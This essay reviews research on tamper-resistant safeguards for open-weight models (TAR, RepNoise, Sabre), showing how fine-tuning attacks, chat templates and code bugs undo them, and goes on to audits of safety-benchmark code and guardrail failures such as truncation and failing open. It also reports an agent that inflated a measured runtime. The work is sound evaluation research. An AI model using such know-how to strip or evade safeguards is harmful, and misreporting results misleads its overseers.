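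In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which is mainly used to suppress knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. After an initial step similar to RepNoise, the training code repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy's predictions on hazardous text stay as uncertain as possible. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps (weight updates), but in the first version of the paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

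Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge close to the dangerous material. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The undefended Llama 3 model scored 70.5 percent on the biology questions. The first version of the paper reported that the TAR model averaged 31.3 percent after the attacks.

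### Five data orders instead of one

Fine-tuning code normally uses a random seed to shuffle its examples. A different order can produce a different model, even with the same data and settings. The original RepNoise code did not shuffle examples and used greedy generation, so repeated runs would have given the same result.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the RepNoise test with the original authors' checkpoint, code, data and judge, but switched shuffling on and ran each attack with five seeds. With shuffling off, the code reproduced the published results. With shuffling on, the published results fell within the range of the new ones, but at two of the three learning rates, which control the size of each update, the worst of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

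TAR's results followed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues used its official code to repeat three attacks from the original paper, which had reported that two failed completely and one partly succeeded, raising the WMDP score to about 45 percent. All three figures fell within the range of the new runs, but each attack also raised the score above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score, in at least one of its five runs.

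The original figures were therefore accurate, but each came from a single run that happened to go well for the defence. If an attack succeeds in a fraction p of runs, the probability that it fails in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)^n.

| Share of runs in which the defence fails | Missed by 1 run | Missed by 3 runs | Missed by 5 runs | Missed by 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 22% | 8% | 1% |
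| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

Repeating a run with a fixed order doesn't help, because if the first run misses the weakness, every repeat will miss it too. Five seeds are much better than one but can't show that a defence is reliable. Even if the defence holds in all five runs, its failure rate could be as high as 45 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

Attackers can also try several seeds and keep the model that works, so a defence's worst run matters most if it is meant to stop a determined person. The average is more relevant to someone who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose and might weaken its protection by accident.

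### Errors in the fine-tuning code

The RepNoise code also had errors. Qi and colleagues found that it included padding tokens in the attack's training loss, so part of the attack's training went into predicting padding. 75.3 percent of the test items also appeared in the data used for both the defence and the attack, which makes it hard to say which side the overlap helped. The code also selected harmful examples by single labels, although the dataset contained repeated prompts with conflicting labels and needed a majority vote.

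Tamirisa and colleagues had enabled shuffling in their tests of TAR, but they later explained that a software library had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, the tests used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. The failure was silent because the settings still specified random orders.

Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks with a widely used Hugging Face training library instead of each team's own training code. This time, the attacks on RepNoise succeeded more consistently and left the model as vulnerable as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally more successful.

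The RepNoise comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the library. In the main text, Qi and colleagues describe the training code as the only difference, but their appendix lists others. They computed the loss only on the response, not the prompt or padding, and they sampled the model's test answers, while the original used greedy generation. The comparison still shows that the original attack was weaker than one an ordinary programmer could run with standard tools.

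### The first and second TAR checkpoints

A chat template raised the first TAR checkpoint's WMDP accuracy without any fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test gives the model a plain question and checks which of the letters A, B, C and D it rates most likely as the next token. The checkpoint scored near 25 percent on this test, the level expected from guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's chat template. The model then tended to answer in sentences, so they had GPT-4o and human readers extract the chosen letters. Accuracy was above 45 percent with both GPT-4o and human extraction, even though they counted any answer without a clear choice as wrong.

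Besides the template, the new prompts also had a start token that the plain ones lacked. In a separate test, adding this token significantly raised the checkpoint's WMDP score. The cause could therefore be the start token, the template's other markers or the way of reading answers, but whichever it was, the model still had knowledge that the standard test had missed.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the weakness to their training data. The dataset meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biology material that TAR was meant to suppress. They cleaned the data, trained a new model and released it in October 2024. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the chat template no longer raised the new model's WMDP score.

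The new checkpoint had other problems. The table compares both TAR checkpoints with the original Llama 3 model. Higher scores are better on the first four tests and worse on the last three.

| Test by Qi and colleagues | No defence | First TAR checkpoint | Revised TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
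| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

The revised checkpoint did better than the first on reasoning and programming, but it could barely do school mathematics. It often produced nonsense in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", which explains the high perplexity. It also answered more harmful requests than the undefended model. Prompt format doesn't explain these losses, because Qi and colleagues tested each model with and without the start token and used the better result for most measures.

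Tamirisa and colleagues measured ordinary ability with MMLU, on which TAR lost only about 10 points. On MMLU the model chooses a letter, while the mathematics and programming tests require it to write an answer. A model that can still pick the right letter but can no longer write coherently would score only slightly lower on MMLU.

### The developers' own limits

Neither team claimed that its defence would stop every attack. Qi and colleagues report that Rosati and colleagues limited their claim to attackers who fine-tune the model and acknowledged that high learning rates could defeat RepNoise. The RepNoise paper was less clear that it tested only a narrow range of learning rates, and it didn't state this restriction as part of the assumed attack.

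Tamirisa and colleagues warn that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. They recommend TAR only as a supplement to other measures. They tested TAR only against fine-tuning, not against other ways of altering weights. They report that TAR lowers general-knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average, and warn that an honest user's fine-tuning could spoil the model if the data contained material TAR suppresses.

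Their first paper had already reported that one kind of fine-tuning largely defeated TAR. But only 2 of the 28 attacks used it, and the main result was an average over all 28. If two attacks had restored the score to 65 percent and the other 26 had left it at 25, the average would have been 28 percent, which looks like almost complete success. The attacks were also less varied than their number suggested, since 20 of them were variations of the same method on the same data.

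After the re-evaluation, Tamirisa and colleagues corrected the seed problem and revised the paper. They found the same variation between runs at 1,000 steps as Qi and colleagues had, but TAR consistently resisted nearly all their attacks for 500 steps. The revised paper tests the biology model against 26 attacks, with three seeds and a default of 500 steps. TAR's average WMDP score after the attacks is 35.2 percent, compared with 61 to 66 percent for the four competing methods in the same table. The comparison still favours TAR, but for attacks much shorter than 5,000 steps. Averaging over three seeds can also make one bad run look like a moderate result.

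The revised paper includes RepNoise in a separate test of harmful requests. After tampering, attacks succeeded 74.5 percent of the time against RepNoise, 63.9 percent against TAR and 72.5 percent against a model with ordinary refusal training. RepNoise ran on an older model than the other two, so its score isn't directly comparable. The accompanying text instead gives TAR's rate as 61.7 percent, which may be left over from an earlier version.

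Both teams also described their methods as removing or unlearning harmful information. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on harmless data alone, and much of the suppressed behaviour or knowledge came back. Tamirisa and colleagues had run a similar check with economics texts, after which the WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent, so harmless fine-tuning doesn't always undo TAR. But data without the hazardous information can't teach it to a model, so the recovery in Qi and colleagues' test is good evidence that TAR had hidden the knowledge without deleting it.

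### Separating the faults

These cases involve three different faults, and correcting one doesn't correct the others.

| Defence | Error in the code | Evaluation too narrow for the claim | Release changed after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabre | A misplaced wrapper hid the gradient | The attacks did less damage than no attack | Two later versions had components missing from the paper |
| RepNoise | The attack trained partly on padding; test items overlapped with training data | One data order and a small range of learning rates | None reported by Qi and colleagues |
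| TAR | A library replaced the chosen seeds | Averages hid the strongest attacks; one test measured ordinary ability | New checkpoint with cleaned data, followed by a revised paper |

An error in the evaluation code means that the published number doesn't measure what the paper says it does. Correcting the error changes the number and may show that the defence is useless, as it did for Sabre. When an evaluation is too narrow, the number can be correct and the conclusion still wrong. RepNoise's evaluation ran the examples in only one order, which isn't a coding error, so the paper needed more runs or a more modest claim.

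Qi and colleagues compare a modest claim to the rating of a household safe, which can certify that the safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful even though a burglar with more time would get in. TAR's revised claim about 500 steps is closer to such a rating than its original claim was, but it still depends on which attacks the authors included. In one of their own experiments, adding a single attack to TAR's training lowered the average score after tampering from 44.9 to 35.2 percent.

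Changing a release is sometimes the right response to a fault. The TAR team explained why it had replaced the checkpoint, gave the new one a different name and later described the change in the paper, so readers can tell which results belong to which model. Sabre's new components had no such description. Even a well-documented change makes older results out of date. The chat-template weakness applies only to TAR's first checkpoint, and the worst nonsense about harmless biology only to its second.

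The evidence for the two case studies isn't fully independent, since Carlini also co-wrote the re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues. But anyone can confirm by reasoning alone that the Sabre figures are impossible, and TAR's authors reproduced the variation between runs themselves. They and Rosati, RepNoise's lead author, also gave feedback on the manuscript by Qi and colleagues.

### Common tests since then

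Such disputes are hard to settle partly because each team chooses its own attacks, data and judge. In February 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues published *TAMPERBENCH*, a shared set of tests. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 openly released models, five of which had added defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. This took about 7,500 runs, whereas the original RepNoise test used one data order per setting.

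Harm was measured with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's worst-case score, the highest of 40 results, was above 0.74, with or without a defence. Taking the highest result exaggerates harm slightly when scores are noisy, but it does so for defended and undefended models alike.

TAR had a small effect. The released checkpoint's worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. Before tampering, the checkpoint scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of that loss to wrongly formatted answers and the rest to wrong answers. StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing responses, so some of TAR's apparent safety may come from a less capable model giving lower-quality harmful answers.

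Hossain and colleagues also wrote their own versions of seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. Their version of TAR reduced the average harm score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. These results depend on new code and default settings, so they don't show exactly how the original versions would have performed.

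TamperBench doesn't list RepNoise among its defences, so it adds no evidence about RepNoise. It also measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while TAR's main claim was about suppressing hazardous knowledge. A model could comply with every request and still lack the knowledge to give a dangerous answer.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a different implementation of TAR for this attack, the harm score on one model fell from 0.39 to 0.22. A defence called Booster reduced the score on another model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, every configuration they tried, tuned or not, had a harm score of at least 0.82.

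## Audits of research code and the checks that find gaps

Carlini found the faults in Sabre by studying that defence in depth, and Qi and colleagues did the same for RepNoise and TAR. Larger audits cover dozens of papers, so they rely on quicker checks, such as testing whether the code runs or using a language model to find conflicts between the code and the paper. These checks miss many of the gaps that matter for safety and flag some problems that aren't gaps.

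### Whether the code runs

Chu, Shen and colleagues (*Benchmark of Benchmarks*, 2026) searched for every benchmark paper on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (false statements by a model) from November 2022 to November 2024, and found 31. Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run each benchmark's example scripts, with up to four hours for set-up and repairs, and the better result was counted. The manual evaluation took over 220 person-hours. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

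| Result | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after changes | 9 | 29% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| Had no code to run | 7 | 23% |

Chu and colleagues write that 61 percent of the repositories need modifications, but that figure includes the ten benchmarks that didn't run or had no code. Of the 24 benchmarks with code, half ran unmodified. The most common obstacles were mismatched library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the tester's machine. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks had a flawless installation guide. Runnability didn't improve significantly over the two years, and the study doesn't cover benchmarks released since.

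Chu and colleagues used citations per day as a proxy for adoption. It correlated at 0.71 with the citation record of a paper's most prominent author. Benchmarks whose code ran unmodified had more citations per day than those without accessible code, but benchmarks whose code needed repairs did not have significantly more. Scores for coding style and maintainability had no significant relationship with citations per day. These are correlations among 31 papers, and researchers can cite a benchmark without running it.

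Whether code runs is also a poor test of whether it matches the paper. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers for the STAI-X 2026 conference. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 (80%) gave no reason to ask the authors for anything. Private data or a very long training run can stop a check even when the code is sound. Three of the 48 successful checks did call for a clarification or repair.

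### Repairs that change the result

When a benchmark doesn't run as supplied, each user has to repair it, and two users can end up running different tests under the same name. Chu and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's Python library, which 21 of the 27 public repositories use. Version 1.0.0 replaced the commands for calling a model. Four repositories used the old commands without stating a library version, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version of the library could run either of those two.

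The two testers repaired these faults differently. One rewrote the calls by following OpenAI's migration guide, while the other added code that translated between the old and new commands or altered the library itself. Both got the code to run, but nobody measured whether their results differed. Chu and colleagues cite user reports, which are weak evidence, that different versions of the library can give different responses to the same prompt and seed.

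Papers that name the same benchmark could report different attack success rates if their code handles failed calls differently. In an invented example, a benchmark sends 200 harmful requests, 20 of the calls time out, and the model complies with 36 of the other 180. One user's repair retries the failed calls, and the model complies with four of them, so the attack success rate is 40 / 200, or 20 percent. Another user's repair returns an empty answer for each failed call, so the rate depends on the judge. A judge that searches for refusal phrases counts all 20 empty answers as compliance, which gives 56 / 200, or 28 percent. A judge that labels empty text harmless gives 36 / 200, or 18 percent.

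Stating exact library versions, as Chu and colleagues recommend, removes the need for most such repairs, but only while the model's provider still accepts calls from the old library version.

### Ninety-two known gaps

SciCoQA, the source of the three types of gap used here, compares the code with the paper instead of testing whether the code runs. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 GitHub issues from 1,890 repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 issues that seemed to describe a gap, and the researchers kept 59 after reading them. GPT-5 also extracted 132 possible gaps from 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper, and the researchers kept 65 of those.

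Two language models then checked the remaining 124 candidate gaps against the papers and code, and the researchers settled any disagreements. This left 92 gaps in 72 papers. Of these gaps, 42 came from GitHub and 50 from the reproduction reports. In 55 percent of the gaps, the code did something different from what the paper described. About half concerned the steps of the algorithm (25 percent) or the training loss (24 percent).

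These numbers don't measure how common gaps are, because a gap entered the dataset only if somebody noticed it, reported it publicly and described it well enough for others to confirm. For 20 of the papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych also checked gaps that three language models had reported but the dataset didn't contain. Including the ones they confirmed, those papers had 129 gaps, or more than six per paper, compared with 1.3 per paper in the whole dataset. The higher rate can't be applied to papers in general either, because each of the 20 already had at least one known gap. Both counts also leave out the bugs and changeable default settings that Baumgärtner and Gurevych don't treat as gaps.

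### Detectors based on language models

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave each paper and its code to 22 models and asked them to list the gaps between the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best, each finding 43 of the 92 gaps (46.7 percent). The others included larger and smaller versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's open-weight models, and models from Qwen, DeepSeek, Nemotron and Mistral. The newest model tested came out in February 2026, and stronger ones now exist. The models had the most trouble finding gaps where the paper left something out.

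Low recall was a bigger problem than false reports. When the researchers checked reports that matched no known gap, 94 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86 percent of GPT-5's were correct. Recall also fell as the paper and code got longer. When the researchers supplied only the code, the best models' recall fell by about half. The models could have identified the gaps they still found from descriptions in the repository or from memory of the paper.

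*Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that divides the work among several agents. Some agents extract claims from the paper and look for each one in the code. Others pick out important steps in the code and look for them in the paper, which is the only way to find a step that the paper omits. The agents then exchange explanations for up to two rounds, because a short sentence in a paper can often describe several valid programs. A filter removes trivial details, such as code that only sets up the computer.

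The table gives results with GPT-5.4 on the same 92 gaps, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Known gaps found | Recall | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 58.7% | 5 |
| Several agents working in both directions | 69 | 75.0% | 24 |
| Dude | 74 | 80.4% | 5 |

Dude's recall with DeepSeek V4 was 75.0 percent. It was also tested with Claude 4.6 and Kimi in a comparison by type of gap, where the average improvement was largest for omissions from the paper. Running every comparison on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 was too expensive, so these results probably understate what the best current models can do.

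Recall may also be lower on new papers. The known gaps come from public reports, which the models may have seen in training, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych found that most models did worst on the most recent papers. On 20 papers from recent conferences, Dude reported 45 real gaps and 3 false ones, while a single agent reported 29 real gaps and 3 false ones. Nobody knows how many gaps those papers contain, so this test can't measure recall.

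Detectors for other tasks do less well. *Beyond the Text* (2026) tests a detector called ReAgent on papers and code written by AI agents. ReAgent only had to decide whether a repository contained any inconsistency, and it had a recall of 82.1 percent and an accuracy of 78.1 percent. These figures and its F1 score imply that about four in ten of its warnings were false. *scicode-lint* (2026), which looks for methodological mistakes in scientific code, was right 97.7 percent of the time on files its developers had prepared and 62 percent on real code. It still found confirmed bugs in 12 of 17 published papers whose code it could check.

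A detector's recall also depends on its instructions. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to find faults in short Python programs that passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. Over eight readings of each program, the model flagged 30 percent of the faulty programs and 16 percent of the correct ones. In another experiment, adding one sentence to the instructions raised the number of faulty programs flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25 out of 56. The task doesn't involve papers, so the percentages don't apply to paper–code gaps.

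### Contradictions in papers whose results repeat

In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which agents turn a paper and its code into a package that others can rerun. They tested it on 36 ICML 2026 spotlight papers. In a separate analysis, agents read these papers and their code without running anything and recorded 238 contradictions, each between an explicit statement in the paper and the behaviour of the code. The agents also recorded 44 cases where the code was missing and 11 where the paper did not cover the point.

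The largest groups of gaps were in training settings (41), the training objective (41) and the data (40). Another 51 concerned evaluation procedures or metrics, where a safety paper would be most vulnerable. One paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its released scripts and 171 saved configuration files use 0.001. Another paper's code squares a distance that the paper doesn't, which changes how strongly training responds to large errors.

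No person has validated the 238 findings, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure how any of them affected results. The agents also judged severity themselves, labelling 73 findings as highly severe. The findings are best treated as places for the authors to check.

In another part of the study, five people independently reran the 36 papers' main experiments, which contain 1,463 selected results. The published value was compatible with the five reruns for 70 percent of the results and incompatible for 13 percent. Missing files, faulty code or limited resources prevented a comparison for the rest.

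Rerunning code can reproduce a published result even if the code contradicts the paper. If a team trained a model with a learning rate of 0.001 but mistyped it as 0.0001 in the paper, their code would reproduce the published number, but an implementation based on the paper might not. A rerun only tests whether the code produces the result, so checking whether the paper correctly describes how it was produced requires comparing the paper with the code.

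Some errors pass both tests. In another of Dong's studies, a program compared the numbers in a report with the results file and the log of the run. It flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. A language model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases. Similarly, if a paper describes a judge that searches 20 characters for refusal phrases and the code does the same, there is no gap between them, even if the judge works badly.

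### Six checks before a release

Developers can find many gaps before anyone relies on their code. The table lists six checks and the support for each. "Evidence" means the check has already exposed a real weakness. "Proposal" means the fault is real, but I know of no published test of the check as a release requirement.

| Check | Fault it can catch | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Compare stored token sequences for sample inputs | A changed chat template, tokenizer or cleaning step | Proposal, though one research toolbox already stores the sequences |
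| Move a known unsafe passage through a long text | Truncation, dilution or badly placed splits | Evidence from 13 guardrail models |
| Measure recall at the shipped threshold | A headline figure that belongs to another threshold | Proposal |
| Force errors | Failing open without warning | Proposal |
| Repeat with several seeds | A result that depends on one lucky run | Evidence from RepNoise and TAR |
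| Rerun the paper's table from the released package | Missing or changed code, settings and data | Evidence from conference papers |

**Token sequences.** The developers choose perhaps 20 conversations and publish the exact token IDs that should reach the model. The samples should include accented letters, capitals, line breaks, a system message and a text longer than the context window. After installing the package or updating a library, a user can compare their own IDs with the published ones without running the model. For an evaluation, the stored sequence also has to include the expected answer, because the missing space in the Llama 2 experiment occurred there. If the template inserts the date, the test has to use a fixed date.

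Researchers can already make this comparison afterwards with the sequences that the toolbox in *AdversariaLLM* stores. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark for scientific programming, uses a similar check for its data files. Each time the code starts, it compares the files with stored checksums (short codes that change if a file changes), so an outdated file can't silently produce a score.

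To check whether a guardrail covers all of a long document, the tester can take a 60-token passage that the guardrail flags by itself and insert it into harmless text to make a 4,000-token document. Moving the passage 30 tokens at a time takes 132 runs. If the guardrail abruptly stops flagging the document beyond a certain position, the code is probably truncating. Weak scores at every position suggest that the surrounding text dilutes the passage, and regular dips suggest that the code splits the text without enough overlap. The tester should also run the harmless text alone, because a guardrail that flags it anyway would seem to pass. It is better to test several passages, because an obvious one may still be flagged when dilution would hide a subtler one.

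To check the shipped threshold, the developers run the labelled test set through the released package with its default settings and evaluate its verdicts rather than its scores. They report recall and the false-positive rate together. With 400 unsafe prompts, a recall of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This check would have given ShieldGemma's users results for an actual decision rule, which optimal F1 does not provide. The results apply only to texts like those in the test set.

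**Forced-error tests** replace the guardrail model with a small program that responds too late, returns nothing, returns "SAFE" in the wrong letter case, or returns "not a number" as the score. The tester also enters an invalid model name. For each fault, the package should follow its documented failure rule and record that the text was not checked. These tests need no graphics processor or harmful prompts. They would have exposed the error handling in Llama Stack and the parsing fault in NeMo Guardrails if they had included those errors.

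Runs with different seeds have to differ in the way the researcher intends. Saving the first ten training examples from each run would have revealed that TAR's seeds were being replaced, because the lists would have been identical. When a paper makes a claim about a determined attacker, it should report every run, or at least the worst one.

One check is to have someone other than the author install the released package on a clean computer and reproduce the paper's main table. Wang and colleagues describe a paper whose released code silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. The validation loss was 8.898 with the released code and 2.288 after a repair, close to the published 2.303. The code ran in both cases, so checking only that it ran would have missed the fault.

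A rerun rarely gives exactly the same number, so the tester also needs a rule for what counts as a match. For five reruns, Wang and colleagues accept a published value within

mean ± 2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

where s is the standard deviation of the reruns, and the margin is never less than 1 percent of the mean. Suppose five reruns of an attack succeed 38, 40, 42, 44 and 46 percent of the time. The mean is 42 and s is about 3.2, so the range is roughly 32 to 52 percent. A published rate of 35 percent would match, and one of 25 percent would not. The wide range is a reminder that five noisy runs can rule out only large discrepancies.

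If an agent reruns the code, someone has to check its logs as well as its numbers. In one of ReproBridge's tests, an agent measured 32.5 seconds on part of the data but reported 206 seconds, a projection to the full set. The better of the study's two automated auditors caught 31 of the 39 invalid results that people had identified.

Rerunning the code behind a published table can't reveal a fault that was already in the code when the table was produced. RepNoise's original code reproduced its published results even though the attack trained partly on padding. The six checks therefore complement each other, and auditors still need to compare the code with the paper.

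### A working example of a warning

JudgeZoo, the companion package to *AdversariaLLM*, contains 13 judges from earlier research, each with a reference set-up. The package issues a warning if a researcher chooses a different setting, such as another language model to apply the judge's written instructions.

A warning suits evaluations because changing the judge is often reasonable. A newer model may be cheaper or more accurate, but the resulting attack success rate is no longer directly comparable with published ones. The warning points this out without stopping the run, but it helps later readers only if the researcher saves it with the results or mentions it in the paper.

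A warning shows that a set-up differs from the reference, but not which version is better. The developers report that some existing judges agree poorly with people or contain bugs, so a researcher could follow the reference exactly and still get a misleading rate. I found no measurement of how often researchers act on the warnings.

Guardrail wrappers could use the same method. A wrapper for Prompt Guard 2 could warn when an input exceeds 512 tokens, and one for Llama Guard could warn when an operator loads a checkpoint with the wrong prompt version. Both warnings are proposals, but they would take only a few lines of code.

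### The cost of checking

Auditing takes time and money that researchers could spend on new work. Building ReproBridge's packages cost an average of $139.61 per paper in language model fees, excluding graphics processors and human review. The developers estimate that savings on later reruns would cover this only after 8 to 13 rounds of reuse, depending on the model. Most papers will never be rerun that often, although a widely used safety benchmark might be.

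Smaller checks take much less work. Hicsonmez and colleagues asked five experienced reviewers to recompute a paper's metric from saved outputs. This took about 5 minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. Comparing tokens and forcing errors should also be quick once someone has written the tests. Repeated training runs take the most time and compute, so it makes sense to require them mainly for claims that a defence survives retraining.

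The people who would have to do these checks are often not the ones who benefit. Chu and colleagues argue that maintaining code doesn't earn authors publications or citations, while users, often early in their careers, spend their own time on repairs. Their testers took about two hours on average to get a benchmark running, including debugging. If 30 groups do the same, they spend 60 hours on one benchmark, probably far more than the authors would have needed to state the library versions and remove the broken file paths.

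Mistaken audits do harm too. Dong and colleagues report that organisers of a reproduction project at ICML 2026 withdrew a claim that a paper was wrong, because their test had compared running times in different units. At STAI-X, a person approved each request before the authors saw it, and the authors could reply. The organisers raised 20 issues this way and eventually closed all of them, although they couldn't confirm full reproduction in some cases. I think this is better than publishing a list of contradictions that only an agent has checked.

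### Code that could be misused

Some safety code is dangerous to publish because it contains working attacks or harmful answers. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses to jailbreaks in a public repository belonging to JailbreakBench, a widely cited benchmark. The repository marked 940 of them as successful, and they included phishing instructions. It had no access controls and no warning about harmful content, though a warning alone would do little to stop somebody looking for such material.

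The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold some files, but seldom the whole repository. The chat template, threshold, failure rule and token sequences for harmless samples reveal little useful to an attacker that a public checkpoint doesn't already reveal. Successful jailbreak responses are riskier to release. Most users don't need them to install a guardrail, but researchers need them to check the judge, so controlled access is better than deletion.

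When authors can't release code, Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest that reviewers check the experiment's logs and recompute its metrics from saved outputs. This could reveal a wrong average or a missing run, but not a misplaced wrapper like Sabre's, because the log would correctly record the results of a weak attack. The authors can also forge the saved outputs. For a defence that people will rely on, giving an independent tester confidential access would be a stronger substitute, though it depends on trusting that tester.

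Concern about misuse is one reason for withholding code. Companies also want to slow competitors, and some researchers say they had no time to tidy their code. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the share of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences they studied. Audits that depend on public repositories therefore cover a shrinking share of papers, and papers without public code may differ from those with it.

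### Code that is better than the paper

A gap can also be an improvement. AdversariaLLM corrects earlier attack code, so its results differ from published ones, and TAR's developers released a new checkpoint after finding a problem in their training data. Requiring code to always match the original paper would mean restoring known faults.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 48 bioinformatics projects in *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* and stress that an inconsistency between paper and code doesn't prove the software is wrong. In their case studies, inconsistencies most often arose from details that the authors had considered inessential. That judgement is often fair, because the average project had about 19,000 lines of code and no paper could describe them all. But Sabre's authors gave the same explanation for leaving out a component that the defence's apparent strength depended on.

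One way to judge whether an undocumented step matters is to remove it and repeat the main test. If the result barely changes, a comment in the code is enough. If recall or the attack success rate changes noticeably, the step is part of the method and users need to know about it.

Even improvements to the code make the published figures out of date. In one of ReproBridge's cases, an agent using the settings in the current repository got an average error of 0.153, which no longer matched the published error. Settings from an older version of the repository, which matched the paper's design, gave an error of 0.130, within the accepted range. A developer who improves a guardrail should therefore give the new version its own name, keep the old one available and rerun the tests behind the published table. Otherwise, users may install the new version and quote the old version's recall.
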